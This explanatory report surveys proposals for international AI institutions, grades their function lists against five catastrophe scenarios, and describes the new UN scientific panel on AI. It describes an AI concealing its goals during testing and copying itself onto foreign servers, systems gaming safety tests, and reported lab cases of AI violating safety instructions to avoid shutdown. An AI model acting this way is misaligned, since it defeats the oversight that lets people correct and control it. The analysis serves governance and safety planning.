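# Function lists in proposals for international AI institutions and the scenarios they assume

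## International AI bodies and the catastrophes they might prevent

Since 2018, researchers, companies, governments and the United Nations have published dozens of proposals for international bodies through which countries would govern artificial intelligence together. Most list the functions the body would perform, such as assessing the science, setting safety standards, checking that developers follow them, pooling research, sharing access to the technology and responding to emergencies. Many are written with a catastrophe in mind, and whether a function would prevent it depends on how the catastrophe unfolds. For example, inspectors who visit data centres once a year may catch a developer who slowly drifts away from the rules, but they would miss an event that begins and ends between two visits.

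*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of the proposals, uses the term "institution" for three kinds of body. Formal organisations, such as the World Health Organization, have a founding document. Treaty bodies and secretariats, such as the Biological Weapons Convention's Implementation Support Unit, support a single agreement. Informal groupings, such as the G7 group of large industrial democracies, bring governments together without a treaty or headquarters. National measures, such as American export controls on AI chips, are not international institutions, though they can change what developers in other countries are able to build.

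Proposals repeatedly use four existing bodies as models. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science for governments without prescribing policy. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards for civil flight, which states then apply at home. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. It also gives states technical help, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) presents this combination as a lesson for AI. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, pools the money and scientists of many countries in one research centre.

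The comparisons have limits. Ho (2023), in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, an article for Google DeepMind, warns that AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology. For example, inspectors can weigh uranium, but anyone with a trained AI model's files can copy them. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars have criticised the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI" in particular. Several proposals instead combine parts of different bodies.

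### From a climate panel for AI to the United Nations

A few proposals predate the current attention to AI. In 2013, Wilson suggested a treaty on emerging technologies that would oblige states to regulate or temporarily prohibit a line of research if a body of experts found reasonable grounds for concern about it. Governments took up the subject in 2018. In March, French president Emmanuel Macron proposed an IPCC for AI when he released France's AI strategy (Miailhe, *AI & Global Governance*, 2018). In June, Macron and Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau committed their countries to "human-centric" AI in the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018), and in December the two governments announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence.

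Catastrophe played little part in this first plan. Under a mandate published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request. The mandate's eight sample themes included data privacy, the future of work, human rights and equity, but none concerned weapons or the loss of control over AI systems. Just over a year after the announcement, WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* reported that the founders had renamed the panel the Global Partnership on AI and that the United States was the only G7 country refusing to join. The United States had joined by the time the partnership launched in June 2020.

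Proposals multiplied in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and large-scale harm became their main concern. In July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed eight functions and sorted them into four possible bodies. The dangers it named were chiefly misuse and accidents. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and two colleagues called for an authority like the IAEA to inspect and restrict superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In October, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) returned to the IPCC as a model, this time for a panel on safety, in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Their group included Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. In a review that year, Maas and Villalobos counted forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions.

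UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened an expert advisory body on AI in October 2023. The body made its final recommendations in September 2024, and the General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI in August 2025.

### Five scenarios

Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause large-scale harm. For example, a few people who want to start an epidemic but lack the laboratory skill might obtain a capable model whose safeguards someone has removed, use it to correct their mistakes over several months, and release a pathogen in a crowded airport. The AI does what its users ask, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) uses that obedience to distinguish misuse from takeover. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Operators can carry out a plan with such a system only if it is aligned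 with them, meaning that it acts on their goals reliably enough for the job. A ruler who uses obedient AI to build a dictatorship is therefore also misusing it.

An accident happens when an AI system causes serious harm through unreliability or incorrect use, without anyone intending it and without the system seeking power. For example, several neighbouring countries might let the same AI product balance their electricity grids. In a heatwave unlike anything in its training data, the system could misread the load and disconnect the wrong lines. All the operators would suffer the same error because they run the same product, and hospital generators could run out of fuel before engineers restored power. Ho and colleagues expect exposure to such accidents to grow, since people have more reason to use more capable systems where mistakes have serious consequences.

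In a sudden takeover, a misaligned AI system gains decisive power within hours to months, before institutions can react. A misaligned system pursues goals that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. For example, a company uses such a system to run most of its research. The system conceals its goals during testing. Over one weekend it copies itself onto rented servers abroad. Six weeks later, before ministers have met, it has so much money, computing power and access to communications networks that no government can shut it down.

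The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts, lists three conditions for an AI takeover. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must be inclined to use that ability, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. An unreliable grid controller may cause a great deal of damage without the scheming that a takeover requires.

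Alan Turing raised the fear of machines escaping their makers, citing Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised it too. In the modern version, a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, credit the original scenarios to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. They add that they probably should not have named this scenario after the book in their questionnaire, because the book describes many others.

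Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, doubted that disaster would take this form and described two others. In the scenario called "going out with a bang", training produces some systems that seek influence. They perform well because doing so helps them gain influence, and tests for good behaviour mostly teach them to look good. Society comes to depend on them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off a chain of failures from which people cannot recover, and the systems no longer have a reason to cooperate. The takeover is sudden, but it follows a long build-up that gives institutions years to act. They may not know that they should, because, Christiano argues, if engineers promptly fix every small failure, there may never be a medium-sized one to serve as a warning.

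Christiano's other path, the "whimper", is an early full account of gradual loss of control, in which people hand decisions to AI over years until they can no longer steer their economies, governments or cultures. For example, a police force adopts AI to reduce reported crime, and reports fall partly because the system finds ways to discourage complaints. Investors and legislators adopt similar tools, each judged by an easily measured number. Fifteen years later the numbers look excellent, but nobody in office can explain how decisions are made, and a country that goes back to human judgement falls behind its neighbours. Christiano expects there may be no single moment when people agree that things have gone wrong.

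Christiano did not claim to have invented these ideas. The blogger Scott Alexander had written in 2016 of an "ascended economy" of companies that trade with one another and no longer need people. Kulveit and colleagues developed the idea more fully in 2025 under the name "gradual disempowerment".

The phrase "loss of control" can obscure the difference between a slow scenario and a sudden one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes people passively ceding control in its definition, citing Kulveit and colleagues. The chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only the active kind, in which systems undermine oversight, and largely leaves over-reliance on AI to another chapter. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts the report's definition because it narrows the focus to the gravest cases. Two governments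 could therefore sign a text on loss of control with different catastrophes in mind.

The fifth scenario is conflict among AI actors, in which several AI systems, or states and companies relying on them, clash or escalate until no party can stop the harm. The standard example comes from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021). Two countries each build an AI system that monitors the other's weapons and is set to answer an attack with total retaliation. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a variant, people read the system's output and give the order themselves, under public instructions to retaliate, with the same result. Critch grants that one could call this an accident and that better detectors would make it less likely. But half of the cause is the arrangement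 itself, in which two sides that deeply distrust each other deter threats with threats and have no way to de-escalate.

Critch's account also had precedents. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2018 text by the political scientist Allan Dafoe on the danger of a war that AI makes worse, and Critch draws on an essay by Zwetsloot and Dafoe about "structural risk", the danger that arises from the relationships between actors. Critch added the claim that such processes continue no matter who carries out the individual steps, so correcting or shutting down one AI system may not stop them. Critch's best-known example, a web of automated companies that slowly crowds people out, belongs under gradual loss of control.

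Some cases are borderline. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists preventive war as one danger. Leaders who believe that the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest have a reason to attack before a rival builds it. Such a war could be fought entirely with conventional weapons, but it becomes a conflict among AI actors once the armies rely on AI to fight it.

### How likely experts think each scenario is

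Experts disagree widely about how AI might cause a catastrophe. In August 2020 Clarke and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. It asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. The five scenarios were Bostrom's takeover, Christiano's two paths, war and misuse. Accidents, in the sense used here, were not listed. The median probability was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios and 20 per cent for "other".

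The medians were similar across scenarios, but individual respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, while 96 per cent of respondents gave at least one scenario 10 per cent or less. The median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 6 (certainty). The respondents had chosen to work on these dangers, and the survey is now more than six years old, but no later survey among the sources here covers the question as directly.

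*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger study, uses different categories. It surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if current practice continued. Their estimate was 21 per cent for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, the category closest to misuse, and 21.5 per cent for "dangerous capabilities", which combines misuse, misaligned systems and plain failure. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, no risk appeared on more than 26.8 per cent of the lists.

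The percentages are high in large part because the study counted any loss of more than 100 billion dollars, or more than a million deaths, as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for the same year. The study therefore provides little evidence about the odds of a takeover or a flash war, but it does show that a panel of experts can still be worried about a wide range of risks after three rounds on the question.

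Some of the dispute is about what AI will be able to do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts who find a takeover implausible argue that systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others consider human extinction a realistic outcome. Experts also disagree about how systems will tend to behave and where people will deploy them, so agreeing about abilities would not settle the dispute.

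### Race pressure

Race pressure is the incentive to cut safety measures so as not to fall behind a rival. Miailhe warned in 2018 of a race to the bottom in safety standards, and Ho and colleagues fear that the geopolitical rewards of AI will discourage states from regulating it. Race pressure is better treated as a contributor to the other five scenarios than as a sixth, because the harm comes from what unsafe systems do or what people do with them. Saeri and colleagues do count "competitive dynamics" as a separate risk, with a 16.6 per cent chance of catastrophe, but their definition describes developers who hurry and are therefore more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts in the same study named race pressure as something that enables the most severe risks.

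Race pressure raises the odds of several harms that call for quite different responses. If a company skips a month of testing, its model may later help a terrorist, fail in a hospital or escape its operators. *Against racing to AGI* likewise lists misaligned takeover, misuse, preventive war and a gradual takeover by AI as separate disasters a race could lead to, so preventing one would not prevent the others. Reducing one danger may even increase another. If AI proves easy to align, a takeover becomes less likely, but more people will have systems obedient enough to misuse.

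The case for a separate category is strongest in the two scenarios driven mainly by competition. In Critch's story of the automated companies, firms that keep people in charge lose out to firms that do not, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with lax ones. Little of the story would happen without this rivalry. Even so, the harm is a gradual loss of control, since people can no longer steer the economy, and competition is the reason they let it happen. An agreement to slow the race would make all five scenarios less likely, but it would not replace detecting a pathogen or containing an escaped system.

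## How a list of functions implies a scenario

A function is a kind of work, such as detecting a pathogen or containing an escaped AI system, regardless of which body does it. Governments turn a function into a mandate by formally assigning it to a particular body. The United Nations' *Mandate implementation review* (2025) defines a UN mandate as a request or directive for action that appears in the Charter or in a resolution or decision of a body of member states. The body assigned a mandate also needs the capacity to carry it out, meaning staff, access, money and authority.

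Mandates often come without the capacity to carry them out. In 2024, more than 15 per cent of General Assembly resolutions ordered new activities "within existing resources", and such orders are more than four times as common as in 2000. A UN review had already identified the gap between mandates and resources in 2006.

A body can also lack the access it needs to carry out its mandate. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives an example. The agency's standard agreement obliged it to ensure that safeguards, its inspections and accounting of nuclear material, applied to all peaceful nuclear material in a country, declared or not. In practice, it concentrated on the sites that the state had declared. After undeclared material and activities were found in some of these countries, the agency began a programme in 1993 to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct.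 Part of the programme needed new legal authority, which states agreed on in 1997, forty years after the agency was founded.

*International AI Institutions* found that most proposals for AI bodies are vague about the specific features an institution would need. Readers of these proposals therefore have no budget, staffing plan or legal text to judge, but they can still ask whether governments would prevent the catastrophe if they adopted the whole list, paid for it and hired good people.

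### Stated targets and assumed scenarios

The stated target of a proposal is the risks its authors say it addresses. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 for agreements to counter the malicious use or malfunction of general-purpose AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes four institutions, including an international agency and an agreement on AI chips. The institutions are meant to assure governments that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI of its time, does not threaten their national security.

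A proposal's assumed scenario is the course of events in which its listed functions would prevent the harm, whether or not the proposal describes it. Suppose a proposal aims to prevent epidemics that terrorists cause with the help of AI, and lists two functions: a yearly scientific report and a certificate for companies whose new models refuse to help with pathogens. These functions work if the terrorists need a new model from a certified company. If they instead use a three-year-old model that anyone can download, the epidemic could still happen even if the scientists publish every report on time and the inspectors certify every company correctly.

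Some authors start from the scenario instead. *International AI Institutions* summarises a proposal by Turchin and others for a UN-backed agency to control dangerous AI. They concluded that the agency would need much tighter and faster controls than existing bodies have, and would in effect be a world government designed to contain AI. Few states would accept such a body, which may be one reason most authors begin with existing institutions.

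### Four questions

The following questions show what scenario a list assumes. They do not come from any of the proposals, although several works contain parts of them.

1. Is there a sign that the body can see before the harm is irreversible?
2. Is the time to detect, decide and act shorter than the time the harm takes?
3. Are those who must act within the body's reach, and are they willing?
4. Can anyone still stop the harm or undo it?

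An international body can use a warning sign only if it learns of it. If a company's private tests show that its model can guide a novice through growing a virus, a panel that relies on published research will not know until the company publishes. Other risks are diffuse and hard to observe directly, and some participants in the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that governments may need to help bring them to light. A body may also understate a sign it has seen. The workshop participants noted that governments with an interest in low estimates can put pressure on the IPCC, which works by consensus, and that its reports have historically understated the pace of climate change.

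The question about time can be written as an inequality:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time from the first visible sign to irreversible harm

For example, suppose that inspectors visit a data centre every 90 days, their governing board needs 14 days to meet and vote, and the host government needs 30 days to enforce the decision. If an AI system begins to escape just after a visit, the response takes about 134 days. In the earlier example of a sudden takeover, no government could shut the system down after six weeks, or 42 days. More frequent visits would not be enough, because even if inspectors lived at the data centre and noticed the escape immediately, the board and the government would still need 44 days.

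The IAEA makes a similar comparison when it plans inspections. Its analysts work out how a state could obtain enough material for a bomb and estimate how long the last stage would take, assuming the state has already built and tested everything else. Turning plutonium metal into bomb components would take 7 to 10 days, pure plutonium compounds 1 to 3 weeks, plutonium in spent reactor fuel 1 to 3 months, and low-enriched uranium 3 to 12 months. The faster the conversion, the sooner inspectors need to detect a diversion. However, the agency's detection goals only loosely match these times. In states that have not accepted the additional inspection powers introduced in 1997, its goal for detecting a diversion of fresh plutonium has been one month, several times the shortest conversion time.

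The agency also plans for both fast and slow diversion. If a state removes a large amount of material at once, inspectors can find the loss by checking the stock between yearly audits. Those checks can reveal a missing container but may miss a few grams taken each week, so inspectors also compare the amount of material that should be there with the amount that is. An AI body would likewise need different methods for a sudden takeover and a gradual loss of control. It would also have to guess how long a takeover would take, because nobody has measured it.

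An institution's reach depends on both law and politics. An inspector has no right to enter a data centre in a country that never joined the agreement, and a government that did join may still protect its leading company. Ho and colleagues expect some states to stay out of arms-control agreements on AI because others might secretly cheat or learn their secrets through inspections. Reach also varies among individuals. *A+AI* (2024) has a table of AI threats and possible protections, which rates a protection as "limited" if it would probably stop careless or poorly funded people but not determined people with large resources. Much of the table is blank, and *A+AI* warns readers not to take the completed cells too seriously.

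The fourth question is separate because a body can learn of a danger immediately and still have no remedy. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, but if it has published the model's files, regulators cannot recall the copies, even though they may learn of the danger within the hour. Harm also varies in how reversible it is. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a work on detecting loss of control from public information, describes a scale with three levels: harm that people can contain easily, severe harm that is difficult but still possible to contain, and permanent harm. An emergency team may be useful at the first two levels, but at the third it can help only by preventing the harm.

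When the function is preventive, the four questions apply to an earlier stage. For example, a safety standard may work by keeping a dangerous model from being released. The sign is then a test result during development, and the time available is the time until release.

A function or list gets one of three grades for each scenario, depending on the four answers. It covers the scenario if all four answers are yes, assuming people do the listed work competently. It helps under conditions if some answers depend on circumstances the list does not secure, such as a rival government's consent. It does not address the scenario if at least one answer is no and nothing on the list would change it.

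*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is a precedent for grading by scenario. It rates four strategies for governing AI by their risk of loss of control, misuse, war and permanent lock-in of a bad regime. An internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI rates low on the first three and medium on lock-in. An American national project to develop AI ahead of everyone else rates low on misuse and high on the other three. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, and the halt, which they favour, rates best in their own analysis. The four questions make such ratings easier to dispute, because a critic can say which answer is wrong.

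### Ho and colleagues' eight functions

Four of the functions Ho and colleagues listed concern science and technology. An international body could conduct or support AI safety research, build consensus on AI's opportunities and risks, develop frontier AI itself, or give more countries access to it, along with the education and infrastructure they need to use it. The other four concern rules. The body could set safety norms and standards, help countries implement them, monitor compliance through audits and licences, or control the inputs to AI, such as computing power, data and models.

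Ho and colleagues then judged whether each function would serve four objectives.

| Function | Spreading beneficial technology | Harmonising regulation | Ensuring safe development and use | Managing geopolitical risk factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support AI safety research | No | No | Maybe | No |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Develop frontier AI | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe |
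| Distribute and enable access to AI | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Set safety norms and standards | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Support implementation of standards | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monitor compliance | No | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Control inputs | No | No | Maybe | Yes |

The first two objectives have little to do with catastrophe. Spreading the technology means bringing AI to countries that companies serve poorly, and harmonising regulation means removing differences between national rules that slow innovation and trade.

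Safe development and use gets a "yes" for three functions (building consensus, setting standards and supporting their implementation) and a "maybe" for five. The text gives the condition behind most of the "maybe" ratings. An international effort on safety research would help if it could speed up the research or spread its results. Monitoring may become necessary if competition tempts states to neglect regulation. Controlling inputs and providing safe forms of access matter more if dangerous systems become cheap enough for many people to build. The ratings therefore depend partly on how AI develops.

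In the table, geopolitical risk gets a "yes" only for monitoring compliance and controlling inputs. Each government needs to know that its rivals are keeping an agreement, and control over computing power makes that easier to check. Ho and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that a shared AI project or a promise of access could persuade countries to join. A "yes" means the function would serve the objective, not that governments could easily carry it out. Ho and colleagues say in a footnote that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides will be very difficult.

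None of the eight functions gives an international body the job of emergency response, such as warning governments, coordinating them or ordering a halt once a dangerous event has begun. The term "accident-response" appears once, in a footnote listing possible topics for safety research. Another footnote mentions that developers could monitor their systems after release and respond to unforeseen risks. Ho and colleagues also suggest that an international project could use its own AI to find failing systems or repair security flaws in critical infrastructure.

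### The scenario behind the eight functions

The three functions that get a "yes" for safety work in sequence. Experts agree that something is dangerous, a standards body writes a rule about it, and specialists help national regulators apply the rule. Ho and colleagues warn that international standard-setting is slow while AI changes quickly. The sequence succeeds if the danger shows up in research or testing long before it causes serious harm, if the dangerous systems come from companies that a participating government can regulate, and if changing or blocking those systems before release is enough. For example, a company in a member country trains a model over several months, tests show that it could help someone make a chemical weapon, and the regulator requires the company to fix this before release.

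Accidents fit this sequence best of the five scenarios. Unreliable systems often cause small failures before a large one, which gives warning and usually time to act. The company and its customers want to avoid accidents, so they have reason to cooperate, and after the first failure engineers can repair the same fault everywhere else. The list therefore covers most accidents. It is weaker against a failure that happens in many places at once, such as the earlier example of one AI product disconnecting several countries' electricity grids in the same heatwave. Standards might have required a test for extreme heat, but no listed function would help the operators respond once the power was out.

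The listed functions help against misuse only in some cases. Testing can reveal a dangerous ability before release, and the company can then add safeguards or keep the model on its own computers. But terrorists will not cooperate and may use a stolen model or one from a country outside the agreement. Control over computing power would help while only large data centres can train such models, but it would help less as training becomes cheaper.

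Sudden takeover is also rated "helps under conditions", because the functions could help only before it begins. Safety researchers might learn to detect a system that hides its goals, or governments might stop a developer from obtaining the computing power to train one. If the system passes its tests and escapes, none of the eight functions is designed to work within weeks. National regulation has a similar weakness. According to *Signals in the Noise*, rules that sort AI systems by their risk in each sector mainly address foreseeable misuse and safety failures rather than systemic misalignment or unexpected autonomous behaviour.

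The list also helps when AI actors are in conflict, because monitoring and input controls could support an agreement between rivals willing to sign one. It does not address gradual loss of control. A panel might describe the problem in its reports, but solving it would require thousands of companies, voters and officials to change how they use AI, and many would lose money by doing so. Their systems could all meet every safety standard while people kept handing decisions over to them.

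These results agree fairly well with Ho and colleagues' main concerns, misuse and accidents. A government that adopted their list to prevent a takeover would be using it against a threat they treated mainly as a topic for safety research.

### Maas and Villalobos's seven models

The proposals can also be grouped by type of body. *International AI Institutions* sorts its forty-nine into seven models. An earlier version, from September 2023, had forty-seven proposals and listed them by model in a table. The numbers below are counts of the entries in that table.

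| Model | What such a body does | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Gives governments a shared account of the evidence | 3 |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Helps governments agree on a response | 6 |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules and helps countries apply them | 6 |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Prevents dangerous production, spread or use, for example through bans, licences and inspections | 16 |
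| Stabilisation and emergency response | Reduces threats to stability, gives warning and coordinates the response | 2 |
| International joint research | Pools money and scientists for a common goal | 11 |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Brings the technology to those who lack it | 4 |

The entries add up to 48 because the governance organisation that Ho and colleagues proposed appears under two models. The count for enforcement is slightly too low because one entry covers several proposals that share a name.

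Most of the models correspond to functions on Ho and colleagues' list. Joint research, for example, combines safety research with developing frontier AI. Emergency response has no counterpart on the list, and only two proposals fall under it, compared with sixteen under enforcement. One is an observatory to help governments prepare for new technologies, and the other is a board to keep relations between states stable as AI develops.

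The contrast is slightly smaller than it looks. Four of the enforcement entries, including a code of conduct for states and an "Open Skies" agreement on AI, are meant to build trust between governments, and Maas and Villalobos note that such measures also contribute to stability. Moving these four to the stabilisation model would give it six entries and leave enforcement with twelve. But none of the four would create a body that acts in an emergency.

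The counts also depend on the review's scope. The review considered only proposals for new international institutions, so it left out plans to give emergency work to existing ones. It listed disaster relief organisations among the types it did not cover, because people rarely proposed them for AI. The counts therefore show what authors were proposing in 2023, and do not measure how well the world was prepared.

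More proposals do not necessarily cover more scenarios. If all sixteen enforcement bodies existed and each inspected only large data centres, they would all miss a dangerous system trained in a small one. Two bodies with different methods of detecting danger could be more useful than sixteen that all use the same method.

Maas and Villalobos raise time as a criticism of emergency response, suggesting that governments might be far too slow to coordinate countermeasures against a misaligned system already in use. The same problem affects enforcement, because inspectors must find a violation and persuade someone to act. Yet according to the review, critics of enforcement have mostly argued about whether AI resembles nuclear weapons. Two of them, Sepasspour and Law, did consider time, but their concern was the decades the IAEA took to acquire its powers, not how fast it could respond to a violation.

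### Objections to reading lists this way

Authors often choose functions because an existing body already performs them, so readers may learn little from the lists about how the authors expect a catastrophe to happen. Ho and colleagues write that their four models have "precedents in existing organizations". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* finds that nuclear models are especially prominent in proposals for setting standards, monitoring compliance and verification. A table in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* matches proposed mechanisms with international precedents. For example, it matches a shared system for classifying AI risks with the IAEA's scale for rating nuclear accidents. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), people who list such precedents have seldom examined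 in detail whether the precedents fit AI.

Other authors choose functions according to what governments would gain by cooperating. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, assessed nine policy areas against four incentives: harm that crosses borders, companies moving to countries with weaker rules, countries' unequal ability to govern AI, and the need for compatible systems. They found strong benefits from cooperating on model evaluations, incident monitoring and oversight of companies that rent out computing power, but lower or mixed benefits for chip distribution. Ho and colleagues, by contrast, gave control of inputs a "yes" for managing geopolitical risk. The two results are compatible, because a measure can matter greatly for one danger and still give most states little reason to cooperate.

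The test asks what a list would achieve if governments carried it out, and the reason for including a function does not change the answer. This objection would be decisive if the test were meant to find out what the authors believed. The IAEA's inspections were designed for material that takes days to months to turn into a weapon. If governments copy them for AI, the inspections will work better against a developer who needs a large data centre for months than against someone who copies a file in an afternoon, even if nobody thought about either case when writing the proposal. The scale for rating nuclear accidents may help governments describe an AI accident to one another, but it would not prevent the first one. The test already accounts for feasibility, since a body that states refuse to join fails the question about reach.

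A second objection is that one function can serve several scenarios, so no list implies just one. For example, Ho and colleagues define safety research to include work on both dangerous abilities, which matter for misuse, and unreliable or misaligned behaviour, which matters for accidents and takeovers. This is a good reason to apply the questions separately to each scenario, as above. Control over computing power may stop a small group from training a dangerous model but do nothing about a trading system that has been running for years.

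Functions also support one another. Research can produce a test that reveals a danger, a standard can require companies to use it, and inspectors can check that they did. Access to AI can help with enforcement, because a country might accept inspections in return for it. Anyone grading the whole list therefore has to consider whether one function provides what another lacks, as well as how each function does alone.

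Ho and colleagues say that their taxonomy is not exhaustive and that the functions could be divided among institutions in other ways. Leaving out emergency response doesn't show that they thought emergencies unimportant. They may have expected other bodies to handle them, or concentrated on prevention because, as they say, some challenges may require international action before the risks materialise. But a government that treated their eight functions as a complete plan would have no institution responsible for responding to an emergency.

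Later lists cover more. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, lists seven building blocks in its online guide *Global Governance of AI*, drawn partly from Maas and Villalobos's work. One is emergency response. The others are red lines, safety standards, technical cooperation, benefit sharing, compliance mechanisms and institutional arrangements. The Carnegie Endowment combines the functions in current proposals into four. One of these, collective security, includes deterring and responding to destabilising uses of AI by states and other groups, and preparing for any existential risks from AGI.

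Whether a function on a list would work depends on the scenario. Deterrence may stop a government that fears retaliation, but it has less effect on an AI system that nobody can punish. A plan to respond within a week might contain a computer virus that spreads over a month, but it would be too slow if two automated defence systems started a war in ten minutes.

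## Scientific assessment commissions

Scientific assessment means gathering the existing evidence on a question, judging its strength, and telling governments where experts agree and disagree. Ho and colleagues call this function building consensus on opportunities and risks. It differs from research, which produces new evidence, and from political consensus-building, in which governments negotiate a common response. For example, if several laboratories test whether an AI model helps novices grow a virus, their experiments are research. Scientists who compare all the results and conclude that the help is real but modest are making an assessment, and ministers who then agree to restrict such models are building political consensus.

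Scientific assessment can be hard to separate from politics. Ho and colleagues wanted assessors to study ways of managing risks as well as the risks themselves, and a report that lists options for ministers comes close to advising them.

### The Commission on Frontier AI

Ho and colleagues proposed an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI, whose experts would assess subjects such as dangerous abilities that also have civilian uses, the effect of regulation on innovation, and AI's potential for sustainable development. One reason was that experts disagreed even about whether AI could cause human extinction, and the disagreement might grow as AI's effects multiplied. Another was that governments might have to act before a danger materialised, which is hard without a shared understanding of where the technology is heading.

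Ho and colleagues expected the commission to struggle with a shortage of research. They noted that 234 scientists drew on 14,000 papers to write a recent IPCC assessment, and that AI had nothing comparable. The commission could attract more research by holding conferences and publishing research agendas. It could also write a common vocabulary for the field, as the biodiversity panel IPBES did. To limit political pressure, it would need a clear buffer between its experts and government officials. Broad membership would make it more legitimate but could make agreement harder. Ho and colleagues judged the aim worthwhile in most circumstances, but they doubted that a commission with broad political representation could build consensus. They suggested that less formal panels might keep up with AI better.

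Other authors wanted a body that did more than review papers. *International AI Institutions* describes a plan by Kemp and others for a panel that would assess AI every three years and produce quick special reports in between. Mulgan and others proposed a Global AI Observatory, which would keep a standard database of AI incidents and a register of crucial AI systems. The database and register would provide evidence that an ordinary assessment body has to wait for others to publish.

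### The UN panel

Two bodies now do much of the commission's work. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN's expert advisory body had recommended. The UN General Assembly set its mandate in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote on 26 August. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Each year they publish a summary report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and they can add thematic briefs. They analyse existing research and do not recommend policy. Governments discuss the findings separately at the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which lasts up to two days.

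The resolution excludes military AI. It asks the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources", a phrase used in many UN mandates that come without new money, and encourages governments, companies and foundations to donate. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

Governments were less united when they appointed the members on 12 February 2026. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the member Russia nominated, over a possible conflict of interest. The panel first met on 3 March and gathered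 in person in Madrid in April.

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July. Its co-chairs are the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Ressa said at the launch that the members had written the report in about a month and a half (*Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that AI is improving faster than people's ability to measure or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be hard for general-purpose models, the best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. A few companies and countries control the development of the most capable systems. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. Besides catastrophe, the panel examined AI's benefits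 in health, education and farming, its effects on jobs and children, and how poorly it serves speakers of most languages.

The panel found no reliable method for keeping highly autonomous AI systems under human control. In laboratory tests, AI systems had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Existing oversight could not dependably catch a system that pretended to share its developers' goals or behaved differently when it recognised a test. The panel also noted that developers were reportedly using AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, and the panel warned that control would become harder if AI systems eventually outsmarted people.

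### The International AI Safety Report

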